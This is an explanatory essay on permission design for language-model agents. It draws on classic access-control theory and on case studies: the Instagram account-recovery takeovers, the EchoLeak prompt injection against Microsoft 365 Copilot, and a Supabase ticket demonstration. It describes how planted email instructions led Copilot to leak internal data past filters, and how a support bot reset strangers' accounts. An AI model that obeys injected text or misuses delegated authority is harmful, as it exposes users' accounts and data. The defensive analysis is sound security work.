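# Delegating authority to language-model agents in access control and permission design

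## Principals, permissions and the confused deputy

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, search office files, write code and shop on websites, which requires access to things that belong to somebody, such as a mailbox, an order record or a payment card. Access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to such things, developed around programs whose instructions were fixed in advance. An agent's behaviour, however, depends on text it reads while it runs, some of it written by strangers.

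Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to decide whose authority it uses and who or what holds its permissions. One answer is that permissions belong to the logged-in human and the model should have none of its own. A stronger claim is that a program should hold no authority if a stranger can steer its decisions with text. Judging either claim requires some terms, most of which are older than the web.

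### How an agent acts

An agent runs as a loop:

1. Code assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read at this step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model reads the context and produces more text. That text may be an answer for the user, or it may be a tool call, a structured request such as the name of an email function with a recipient and a message body.
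3. Ordinary code parses the tool call and runs it, using whatever credentials (passwords, keys, login tokens) the developer has set up for that tool.
4. The code adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

Only the third step changes anything outside the program. The model emits text, and a model that emits a request to delete a file has deleted nothing until some code with the right to delete files acts on it. Agents that operate a web browser are no exception. The model emits a description of a click, and the browser sends the click to the website together with the cookie that marks the user as logged in. (A careless developer can paste a password into the context, and then the model's output may contain it, but nothing in the design requires this.)

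A check can run after the model proposes a tool call and before the call is executed. The checking code has access to the tool's name, the arguments and the credentials, and it need not rely on the model's stated reasons for making the call.

### Who may do what

Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually by testing a credential such as a password. Authorization determines what that party may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on multi-user computers, defines a principal as the entity in the system that receives authorizations. In its account, a user picks a principal and proves a right to use it, for instance with a password. The system then labels every computation that follows with that principal's identifier. A modern login does much the same and creates an authenticated session, a period of use that the system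 has tied to a particular person.

A permission is a rule that lets a principal perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource. Authority is broader and covers everything a principal can bring about with the permissions it holds or can borrow. For example, suppose a clerk has no key to the safe, but a manager opens it whenever the clerk asks. The clerk has authority over the safe, even though a list of the clerk's own permissions would not show it.

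*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) arranges permissions in a table called the access matrix. Each row represents a party that can make requests, each column represents a resource, and each cell lists the operations the party may perform on the resource. An airline example from Saltzer and Schroeder fits into a small access matrix, here with a row added for passengers.

| | Reservations | Passenger list for a flight |
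|---|---|---|
| Reservation clerk | make, cancel | none |
| Boarding clerk | make, cancel | print, for own flights |
| Passenger | make, cancel own | none |

The airline keeps the passenger list from reservation clerks because it wants a manager at the right level to review any police request for the list.

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. Storing it by column gives each resource an access-control list of the parties that may use it. Storing it by row gives each party a list of the resources it may use, and each entry is usually called a capability. Under Lampson's rules for changing the matrix, a party that does not own a resource may copy a permission for it into another party's row only if the permission carries a copy flag. He argued that without this restriction, nobody could stop a buggy program from giving away access it had received.

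A matrix protects nothing unless some component checks every request against it. Security engineers call that component a reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object, covers the second requirement. They add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

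Lampson's paper illustrates "foolproof" well. In its model, programs communicate only by messages, and the system puts the sender's number at the front of each one. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot alter the first number. A language model's context offers nothing as strong. Code can label each passage with its source, but the model processes the label and the passage together, and nothing forces it to follow the label over the passage.

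For the same reason, a rule in the developer's instructions, such as a limit on refunds, is not a reference monitor. Other text in the context can weaken it, and nobody can completely test a network with billions of parameters. A limit enforced in the code that runs the refund tool can meet all the requirements.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job needs. They justify the rule mainly because it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also reduces the number of programs that someone must audit after a misuse. A companion rule, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless it has been explicitly granted. Neither rule stops a program from misusing the permissions it needs.

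### Two meanings of "principal"

In law and economics, a principal is a person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts, as an estate agent acts for a seller. In security, the program that acts may itself be a principal, because a system can give it an account, grant it permissions and record requests under its name. The two uses have a common root. Saltzer and Schroeder took the word from the computer scientists Dennis and Van Horn because of its association with the legal concepts of authority, accountability, liability and responsibility. They noted that, of these, computers usually mechanize only accountability.

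"Delegator" is a clearer name for the party on whose behalf an agent acts, and it leaves "principal" free for its security sense. Suppose a passenger tells an airline's chatbot to cancel a booking. The passenger and the airline are both delegators, in different ways. The booking system may log the cancellation under the chatbot's own account, in which case the principal in the log is neither of them.

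Even without agents, principals and people do not match one to one. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user with two principals, one of which has no access to some valuable data, so that the user can do unrelated work without risking an accident. They also imagine a committee with a principal that no single member can use alone. They acknowledge that they simplify by holding the individual guiding the computation accountable, when the user, the programmer and the maintainer may share responsibility. That simplification is much harder to make with a language-model agent, because whoever wrote a web page the agent read may also have guided the computation.

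### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of misused authority involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Norm Hardy tells this "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

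The billing records were in the same directory, in the file (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Nobody had broken in, and the operating system had applied its rule correctly. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own authority over SYSX to write the statistics, and it had no way to keep the two separate. That makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

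Having the compiler check for protected file names would not have been an adequate fix. Refusing every output file in SYSX might have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, and the debugging code was older than the name SYSX. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one arrived. Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when the staff granted the license, and to discover this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

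Tymshare changed its system by adding an operation, which Hardy describes as switching hats, that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use for a given request. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the customer's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

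### Why lists allow the attack and capabilities prevent it

An access-control list records which principals may use a file, but not how a principal got the file's name. In this case, the source of the name was the only thing wrong with the request.

If Tymshare had given each file in SYSX its own access list and left the compiler off the list for BILL, the billing records would have survived. But the compiler has to be on the list for STAT, so a customer could still wipe out the statistics by naming STAT as the output file, a problem Hardy tells his readers to remember. Least privilege therefore reduces the number of files a customer can overwrite this way, but not to zero. In the version of the story in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016), the compiler writes the bill itself, so it has to be on the list for the billing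 file too.

Combining the two parties' rights does not help either. If a request succeeds whenever the customer or the compiler has permission, the attack still works. If it succeeds only when both have permission, the compiler cannot write its statistics.

The underlying fault is ambient authority, which applies to any request a program makes, with no indication of which right the request relies on. A capability, in the full sense of the word, removes this ambiguity because it is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies a capability for the output file instead of a name. The compiler writes the statistics through its own capability and the debugging output through the customer's. A customer who has no right to write to the billing file has no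 capability for it, and can't make the compiler write there by supplying the file's name.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that a list-based system cannot have it. An access-control list is kept with the resource and identifies the users who may access it. Users therefore need a separate set of names to refer to resources, and those names carry no rights. The paper also argues that lists and capabilities differ in how rights pass from one holder to another, contrary to the common belief that the two must be equivalent because both store the same access matrix. The matrix records only who holds which rights at a given moment.

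Saltzer and Schroeder observe that capabilities make accountability harder to pinpoint, because a capability does not show how its holder got it. They report that most real systems combine the two designs, checking human users against an access control list and then using temporary capabilities internally. Hardy was more critical of such mixtures, writing that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms got more of the combined disadvantages than of the advantages. He worked for a company that had its own capability-based operating system, which is some reason to discount his enthusiasm for capabilities, but his analysis of the compiler does not depend on that enthusiasm.

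A different limit of capabilities matters more for language models. Rajani and colleagues offered what they believed to be the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks, then proved that capabilities cannot prevent all such attacks. Capabilities can stop an attacker who explicitly designates a target he has no right to use, but not always one who designates it implicitly. For example, a compiler might hold capabilities for two of its own files and choose which one to overwrite based on a number the customer types. The customer then decides which file is overwritten without supplying a file name or a capability.

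Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs under which capabilities suffice, but they say these restrictions make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They propose provenance tracking instead, in which the system records whose input has influenced each value and uses that record to decide whether to allow a write.

### What changes with a language model

An agent can become a confused deputy in much the same way as Hardy's compiler. It holds authority for its work, but other people supply part of its input, so that authority can end up serving their purposes. *Security Like It's 1977*, a blog post from the security-software company Semgrep, makes this comparison for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. A client program that connects to several tool servers, such as those for files, a database and a command line,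 gathers authority from all of them, and the model can then call any tool at any step. According to the post, there is no mechanism for restricting a request that arose from the email server to email tools. This is another case of ambient authority, though a developer who controls the client can add such a check.

Unlike an agent, Tymshare's compiler followed the same instructions on every run, and the attacker exploited only one input, the name of the output file. With enough patience, the staff could have listed every place where the compiler wrote to a file. In an agent, text the model reads can change which tool it calls, with what arguments, and whether it continues the user's task.

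Untrusted text is text an agent reads that comes from someone with no right to direct it. Prompt injection is untrusted text that changes what a language model does. Say a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email. One message contains a passage that reads like an order to forward invoices to an outside address, and the model then outputs a tool call that forwards them. The agent's code runs the call with the user's mail credentials. The call passes an identity check because the session is genuine and the user is allowed to forward invoices.

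Whether text counts as untrusted depends on what it is about. A customer chatting with a shop's agent is entitled to give it instructions about their own order but not anyone else's.

Prompt injection and the confused deputy often occur together, but each can occur alone. If an agent with no tools succumbs to prompt injection, the user gets a bad answer. An agent with a powerful account of its own can be a confused deputy without any injection, such as when someone openly asks it for a file they could not open themselves and it complies. Training a model to ignore stray instructions in documents would not prevent that.

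Tymshare's "hats", which let a program declare which authority a request relies on, work less well for language-model agents than they did for programs in the 1970s. The declaration is useful when the program's author has written it into the code. If a model chooses the authority, text that influences the model can change that choice.

Capabilities offer better but still partial protection. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that removing confused deputies requires combining designation with authorization, so that a grant states which actions apply to which resource. A stranger's email could then mention a file without giving the agent any new means of opening it. But the agent already holds the references its task needs, and the text it reads can influence which of them it uses. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities cannot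 always stop this kind of influence. An agent with one capability for reading a mailbox and another for sending mail can leak the mailbox's contents without exceeding its rights at any step.

### Where an agent's permissions come from

Every tool call has to run with somebody's permissions. Suppose the airline puts an agent on its website to change bookings. In the matrix, the agent can have its own row or use the passenger's, or the airline can write a new row for each job.

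Giving the agent its own row means giving it a service account, which belongs to the program and has the same rights whoever is using it. To serve every passenger, the account needs rights over every passenger's booking. Hardy's compiler was in the same position. The airline's safety then depends on code that identifies which passenger is asking and restricts the agent to that passenger's bookings. The booking system's log also lists every change as the agent's, unless someone designs it to record more.

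If the agent runs inside the passenger's authenticated session, it cannot reach other people's bookings, and the passenger cannot use it to get more access than their own login allows. The drawback, which Hardy mentions in passing, is that anyone who runs a program yields their authority to it. Trojan horses (harmful programs that pass for useful ones) do their damage this way. A passenger who only wants to move one flight also lets the agent cancel the return journey, change the contact address and spend the air miles, and the agent may be reading web pages and emails by strangers while it holds those rights.

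The remaining option is a task grant, a set of permissions that the system issues for one task and that expires when the task ends. For example, a grant might let the agent change the date of one booking and charge no more than a given sum. This option comes closest to least privilege, and it resembles the temporary tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described. Task grants are hard to write because one that is too narrow stops the agent partway through the job, and one that is too wide gives it as much authority as the whole session would. Someone also has to decide what the task needs before the agent reads any untrusted content, because that content could influence a grant the model writes afterwards, just as it could influence any other output.

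## Meta's account-recovery assistant and the case for checking the human session

An account-recovery service needs unusually broad rights because it must be able to reset the password on any account whose owner cannot log in. In spring 2026, strangers used Meta's AI-assisted account-recovery service to take over people's Instagram accounts.

### What happened at Instagram

Meta tested an AI support assistant in late 2025 and released it widely on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. Meta's launch post (2026) promised that the assistant could answer users' questions and also act for them, for instance by resetting passwords. It would be able to take these actions on Facebook first and on Instagram later. But Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with select cases in the United States and Canada.

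The fullest account of what went wrong is a letter that Meta's lawyers sent to state attorneys general on 5 June. Meta calls the tool High Touch Support in the copy for Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026). A person locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any email address that did not belong to the account, but it sent the link to the address the person supplied. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

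The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Neither the listing nor the letter makes clear whether the total is worldwide or only for the United States. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted accounts that had no two-factor authentication, had their password reset through the tool, and had probably been entered by an intruder. The true number may be lower, because some of the supposed intruders may have been the accounts' owners.

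The abuse may have started before 17 April. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relays a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. Those discussions don't prove that anyone was using the flaw then, but if the report is right, outsiders knew of it about two months before Meta did.

The attack became public at the end of May, when pro-Iranian images appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

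Meta says it disabled the tool, including the faulty code, on the day it identified the abuse, and cancelled the reset links the code had produced. It then required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It planned to relaunch the tool only after adding a step that compares the email address with the account's records before any reset starts. It was also reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

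On 1 June, a Meta spokesman said the company had resolved the issue, but Android Authority reported that takeovers were continuing. Some users claimed that Meta had only closed off the chatbot and left the faulty code running behind it. Their claim remains unconfirmed and would contradict Meta's letter.

### Whether anyone tricked the chatbot

Most press reports blame the chatbot. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which a hacker gives the bot a username and asks it to link the account to a new email address. The bot then sends that address a code that allows a password reset. The video seems to be genuine, since eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account* notes that TechCrunch confirmed the code had arrived in the inbox shown in the video.

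Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a separate code path failed to verify the address because of a bug.

Both accounts can be true, because the press describes what the attackers typed and Meta describes why the system acted on it. But they suggest different repairs. If the attackers fooled a model that was supposed to judge ownership, Meta might train the model to be harder to fool. If ordinary code omitted a check, a web form connected to the same code would have failed in the same way, and training the model would only hide the bug.

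The evidence suggests that the missing check was the main cause. The request in the video contained no elaborate story and no hidden instructions. Willison (2026), the software developer who coined "prompt injection", thought this attack hardly qualified as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for giving a support bot the power to skip through the entire recovery process. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, compared AI bots to human support staff, whom attackers also talk into handing over accounts. That danger is real, but the attackers in this case do not seem to have had to persuade the bot much.

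Still, Meta's explanation deserves some caution because it comes from the company's own lawyer, and Meta has not published code or logs that would let anyone test it. Even if the tool worked "as intended," the intended design may have been flawed. If Meta designed the tool to accept a destination address from a stranger and pass it on, the design depended entirely on a check somewhere else.

The code sent to the new address could not replace that check. Reading back a code proves that someone can read mail at the address that received it, but if they supplied that address themselves a minute earlier, it does not show that the Instagram account is theirs.

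Meta's tool was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and exploiting it did not require prompt injection. The recovery system could reset any password, and a stranger supplied the name of someone else's account.

### Conflicting reports on two-factor authentication

Meta says the attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video said much the same, and they had no obvious reason to understate what their method could do. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to clarify that hackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts but had not taken them over.

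Other reports include claims that accounts were hacked despite having two-factor authentication. Android Authority reported that Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for examining the code of apps, said this had happened to one of her secondary accounts. TechRepublic's *Meta Instagram Recovery Flaw Exposed More Than 20,000 Accounts* (2026) cites a BleepingComputer report in which several users said the same, and adds that Meta has not publicly explained whether the flaw could have affected such accounts.

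Some of these users may have found their password changed and assumed someone had gotten into the account. That would not explain Wong's case if the details are right. Meta's total does not show whether accounts with two-factor authentication were taken over, because the company counted only accounts without it. Two-factor authentication probably stopped the method in the video, but there may have been a second method.

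If the second factor did stop the attack, it was because the login software requires it after a password reset, and nothing a person types to the support bot changes that requirement.

### The argument for session-bound permissions

The same reasoning supports a general rule about where an agent's permissions belong:

1. Text carries no proof of who wrote it.
2. If a model can use a right just by producing the appropriate output, that right is open to anyone who can write text the model reads.
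3. A login is a proof of identity that travels over a channel the conversation cannot forge.
4. Therefore, the code that runs a tool call should take the user's identity from the authenticated session, and the model should hold no rights of its own.

An owner and a thief can type the same sentence claiming to own an account. Text can contain a secret, such as a password or a one-time code, but then the proof comes from code that compares the secret with a stored record, not from the model's assessment of the message.

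The premise about open rights still allows that a well-trained model could refuse nearly all improper requests. But attackers can try again. If a model refused a kind of request 99% of the time, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a service can limit how many a person makes. Even so, a 99% refusal rate is poor for access control, though it would be impressive in a conversation.

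When a user logs in to a website, by contrast, the server checks the password and creates a long random identifier for the session. The browser stores the identifier in a cookie and attaches it to later requests, and the server looks it up to find whose session it is. A chat message may travel in the same request as the cookie, but the server uses only the cookie to identify the sender, so typing someone else's name in the message does not change the result. The identifier plays much the same role as the sender's number in Lampson's message system, which the sending program could not alter.

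An attacker can still take over a session by stealing its cookie or picking up an unlocked phone, but either attack requires more than persuasive text.

"The model should hold no rights" means that the model has no account or credential on any system, and that the code running its tool calls uses the user's permissions. The model still has authority, because its output can trigger any action that code will run in that session.

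### Two versions of one function

Suppose a support assistant has a tool that changes the email address on an account. The two versions below are illustrations and are not based on Meta's code.

```python
# Version A: trusts the account chosen by the model
def change_email(account_id, new_email):
    accounts.set_email(account_id, new_email)

# Version B: takes the account from the session
def change_email(session, new_email):
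    accounts.set_email(session.user_id, new_email)
```

In version A, the model fills in both arguments. If a stranger asks to change the address on someone else's account and the model makes the matching call, the function changes the address.

In version B, the model fills in only the new address. The server supplies the session, which never appears in the tool description that the model reads. Even if a stranger convinces the model that they own someone else's account, the function will change the address on the stranger's own account. This protection disappears if a developer makes the session identifier an argument that the model fills in.

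A developer could also fix version A by adding a line that compares `account_id` with the user in the session and stops if they differ. This works only if every function has the line. In a large system, someone will eventually write a function without it or reach the same database by another route. Meta's description of its bug fits this pattern. Version B is safer because it has no account argument that a developer could forget to check. Capability designers blame confused deputies on the separation between naming a resource and having the right to use it, and version B removes that separation too.

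Version B does not stop prompt injection. A document that a logged-in user asks the agent to read could still make the model call `change_email` with an attacker's address, and the function would put that address on the user's own account.

### A payroll assistant

The same choice arises with the account an agent uses to reach a database. For example, a company might give its staff an assistant for questions about pay. Any employee may ask about their own salary, and payroll managers may look up anyone's.

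The quickest way to build the assistant is with a service account. The developer creates a database login for the assistant and lets it read every salary, because any employee might ask a question. The developer then instructs the model to discuss only the salary of the person asking. When an employee asks about a colleague, that instruction is the only safeguard. If the model produces the query anyway, the database returns the salary, because the request comes from the assistant's account, which may read every row.

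The alternative is to run each query with the rights of the logged-in employee. The model can produce the same query, but the database applies the rules for that employee.

| | Service account | Employee's own rights |
|---|---|---|
| Employee asks for own salary | database returns it | database returns it |
| Employee asks for a colleague's salary, and the model queries it | database returns it | database returns nothing |
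| Payroll manager asks for an employee's salary | database returns it | database returns it |
| Name in the database log | the assistant | the person logged in |

When the assistant runs with the employee's own rights, salaries the employee may not see never enter the context, so the company does not need the model to keep them secret. This holds only if the developer keeps different people's conversations apart. If the assistant looks up a salary for a manager and stores it in a memory that all staff share, the next employee to ask could get it without a database query.

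A careful developer can make the service account much safer by having ordinary code add a restriction to every query that limits the results to the session user's rows. Many websites have worked this way for years. But if one query lacks the restriction, the service account exposes everyone's salary, whereas the same query run with the employee's own rights would still return only that employee's salary.

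Service accounts also have legitimate uses. A report that runs overnight has no logged-in employee whose rights it could use, and a log that lists only the employee's name doesn't show that an agent made the query.

### When there is no session

Account recovery is a hard case for the argument because a person who asks for help getting into an account is not logged in to it. Meta's product page for the assistant lists logged-out users separately from logged-in ones, and Meta offers the logged-out users help with access to their accounts. If the assistant called version B of the function, it would find no user in the session, whether the person was the owner or a thief. A rule that every check must use the session would, if applied literally, make account recovery impossible.

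The premises support a broader rule, though: code should verify some proof of ownership that a person cannot produce just by typing a claim. In account recovery, that proof is usually control of the email address on file. The owner normally registers that address while logged in, so a link sent there relies on an earlier session.

A recovery function built on this principle would accept only a username, look up the registered address and send the link there. A stranger could still send the owner unwanted emails, but would never receive a link. Meta's planned repair keeps the address as an input and compares it with the account's records. That gives the same protection, provided no other path skips the comparison.

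Neither design helps an owner who has also lost access to the old mailbox, so a company needs other evidence of ownership. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes systems that recognise a person's usual device and familiar locations, as well as an optional selfie video. Such evidence can raise or lower the company's confidence that the person owns the account, but it doesn't prove ownership.

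Evidence from outside the conversation can also be forged. Engadget suggests that the chatbot relied partly on the user's location, which the attackers disguised. According to TechRepublic, BleepingComputer also reported that attackers had beaten Meta's face check with an animated image of the account's owner. If these reports are right, the session argument needs a qualification, because sending proof over a separate channel isn't enough if that channel is also easy to forge.

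Stricter checks keep out more of the real owners. A security blog quoted by KrebsOnSecurity estimated that recovering a locked account, especially a valuable one, could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. 404 Media reported that people who had lost their accounts found no way to reach a human. A company has to decide how many thieves it will let in to avoid shutting out an owner, and it can make that decision in advance and put it into code. The model can then explain the options and collect the evidence, but it should not be able to waive a requirement for someone with a convincing story. Human staff could handle the exceptions, although, as Goldin's comparison suggests, they can be fooled too.

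A company also cannot avoid giving some program broad rights. If people who are not logged in can reset their passwords, the recovery service must be able to act on every account, which effectively makes it a service account. The company can still choose how much each right allows. A right to send a reset link to an account's registered address is far less dangerous than a right to send one anywhere, even though both cover the same accounts.

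### Treating the agent as its user

Under the session argument, an agent should have no more access than its user. A stronger position is that systems should treat the agent as its user and let it do everything the user may do. Perplexity, which makes a web browser with a built-in agent, has taken this position in its dispute with Amazon over shopping on customers' behalf. Because Perplexity sells the agent, its position is not independent evidence that the arrangement is safe.

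The strong position is appealing in the payroll example because the company has already decided which salaries each employee may see, so an agent that uses the employee's rights needs no new rules. But the position gives no guidance in a case like Instagram's, where the person asking for help is not logged in, so the agent has no user's rights to use.

The premises of the session argument show that an agent should identify its user from the login, but they do not establish the strong position. They also imply that anyone who writes text the model reads could use any right available to the agent, including the user's own rights. Shared sessions are another problem, because the person typing may not be the one who logged in.

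Many websites already ask logged-in users for their password again before sensitive actions, such as changing an email address or sending money, because they don't consider a session alone sufficient. An agent that could supply the password itself would defeat the purpose of asking.

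## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the limits of the user's own permissions

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, already worked as proposed in the session argument. It answers an employee's questions using files and messages that the employee is already allowed to open. In January 2025, security researchers found that a stranger could still access those files by sending the employee an email. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

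### From an outsider's email to an insider's files

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the flaw. Ravia heads the team, then called Aim Labs, that found it. When an employee asks Copilot a question, its software searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history, and adds to the model's context whatever looks relevant. Only the organisation's staff can put questions to Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and the search may later pick out the text of that email as relevant.

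The researchers sent an email that contained instructions. Once the search had placed the email in the context beside internal material, the model followed the instructions and included sensitive passages in its answer. Copilot could not send email, but its answer caused the employee's browser to make a web request that carried the passages to an outside server. The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or click on anything. According to Ravia, the attack could have leaked anything in the context, including the whole chat history.

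Ravia compares this to a program with few rights that gets a "suid" program to open files for it. On Unix systems, a suid program runs with its owner's rights, no matter who starts it. This is another example of the confused deputy, but Hardy's compiler misused its own authority, while Copilot used the employee's authority, which it needed to answer the employee's questions.

Nobody seems to have used EchoLeak against a real target. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public documents, dates Microsoft's fix to May 2025 and its advisory to 11 June. The copy of that advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, marks it as not exploited, and requires no action from customers. According to Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the servers and was best placed to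 know, although the advisory doesn't explain how Microsoft checked.

Reddy and Gujral overstate the novelty of EchoLeak when they call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists similar findings against more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia claims more narrowly that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product that did not depend on specific user behaviour or restrict what an attacker could take.

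### Every access passed its check

Followed step by step, the attack consists of operations that somebody had good reason to allow.

| Step | Rule that applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider sends the email | anyone may write to an employee | allowed |
| Copilot reads the email | the employee may read their own mailbox | allowed |
| Copilot reads internal files | the employee may read those files | allowed |
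| Copilot shows its answer | the employee may see text drawn from those files | allowed |
| Browser contacts a Microsoft service | Copilot's page may load images from an approved list of addresses | allowed |
| The service contacts the outside server | the service may fetch outside content | allowed |

The last part of the chain did involve ordinary bugs. Microsoft had a filter to strip outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. A classifier for spotting malicious instructions in emails also missed this one. Microsoft never meant the data to get out, but neither safeguard was an access check. The checks on reading all worked as intended, since the employee was logged in, had asked a genuine question, and had permission to open the files.

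Ravia describes the fault as a breach of least privilege, because an email from outside the organisation should not be able to draw on data from inside it. This stretches Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, because Copilot's job was to answer questions on any subject from the employee's files. Reddy and Gujral also cite least privilege for the step in which Copilot retrieves the email. For the steps that carry data out, they cite information flow enforcement, another entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, which describes the fault more accurately.

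### Permitted operations and permitted flows

A flow moves information from one resource to another and takes at least two operations, a read and a later write. Lampson's access matrix has a cell for each operation but none for the combination.

Suppose an employee has 1,200 permissions, 1,000 to read documents and 200 to message recipients. Together, these let the employee send any of the documents to any of the recipients, which gives 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 combinations. If the employee asks an agent to send one report to one client, they intend only one of these combinations, but an agent with the employee's permissions is also allowed the other 199,999. Many are harmless, such as sending a colleague a document the colleague can already open, but the access matrix doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones, such as sending the salary file to a supplier.

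Removing permissions is a clumsy way to block unwanted pairs of documents and recipients. To keep one document from one recipient, an administrator has to withdraw the employee's right to read the document, which blocks 200 pairs, or the right to write to the recipient, which blocks 1,000. Halving both lists still leaves 500 × 100 = 50,000 pairs, and cutting them to ten documents and five recipients leaves 50. The permissions match the employee's intention exactly only when one document and one recipient remain.

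A company could instead write a larger table with a cell for every pair. The trouble is in enforcing it. A mail server receives a recipient and some text, and the text may be a paraphrase of one document or a mixture of six. To apply the larger table, the server would need a record of what the model had read before it wrote the message. (CaMeL and Fides, two research designs, track data in roughly this way.)

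All 200,000 pairs were open before the company had an agent. The company relied on employees to choose sensibly among them, and it could discipline anyone who didn't. An agent makes some of those choices for the employee, and an outsider's email can influence them. Giving an agent the same permissions as its user can therefore mean trusting it more than the user, because the permissions were acceptable only in combination with the user's judgment.

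### An agent with a developer's rights

A 2025 demonstration involving Supabase, a database hosting company, showed the same fault in an agent with much broader permissions. The agent, used by a developer, had full rights over a database while it read support tickets written by customers.

Such an agent can become a confused deputy for any customer who files a ticket, reading tables that the customer has no right to see. Because its full rights also let it write to the database, it could copy what it finds into a record that the customer can see, such as a reply to the ticket. Blocking outside connections would therefore not be enough to stop the leak.

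Least privilege would have helped a good deal here, since reading tickets doesn't require access to every table. Limiting the agent to its user's own rights might not have helped at all, because a developer who administers a database usually has full rights too.

### Two rules of thumb

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. He advises people who connect tools to a model themselves never to combine all three. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way, so removing any one prevents the theft, however easily the model is fooled. He argues that nobody can yet make a model reliably ignore instructions from the wrong source. He scorns products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

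Users can easily assemble the combination by accident. In one of Willison's examples, a developer got all three parts by installing a single connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, which could read public reports that anyone may file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits Willison's idea as one of its sources, turns the advice into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

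- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

"Session" here means one run of the model with a single context, not the user's login session. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, such as deleting a file or paying a deposit, which an attacker can use to do harm without stealing anything.

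Meta works through an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Each way of satisfying the rule costs the user something.

| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | reads mail only from trusted senders | summaries of mail from strangers |
| Private data | runs where there is nothing sensitive, such as a test environment | help with their real inbox |
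| External communication | writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has approved the draft | automatic replies to new contacts |

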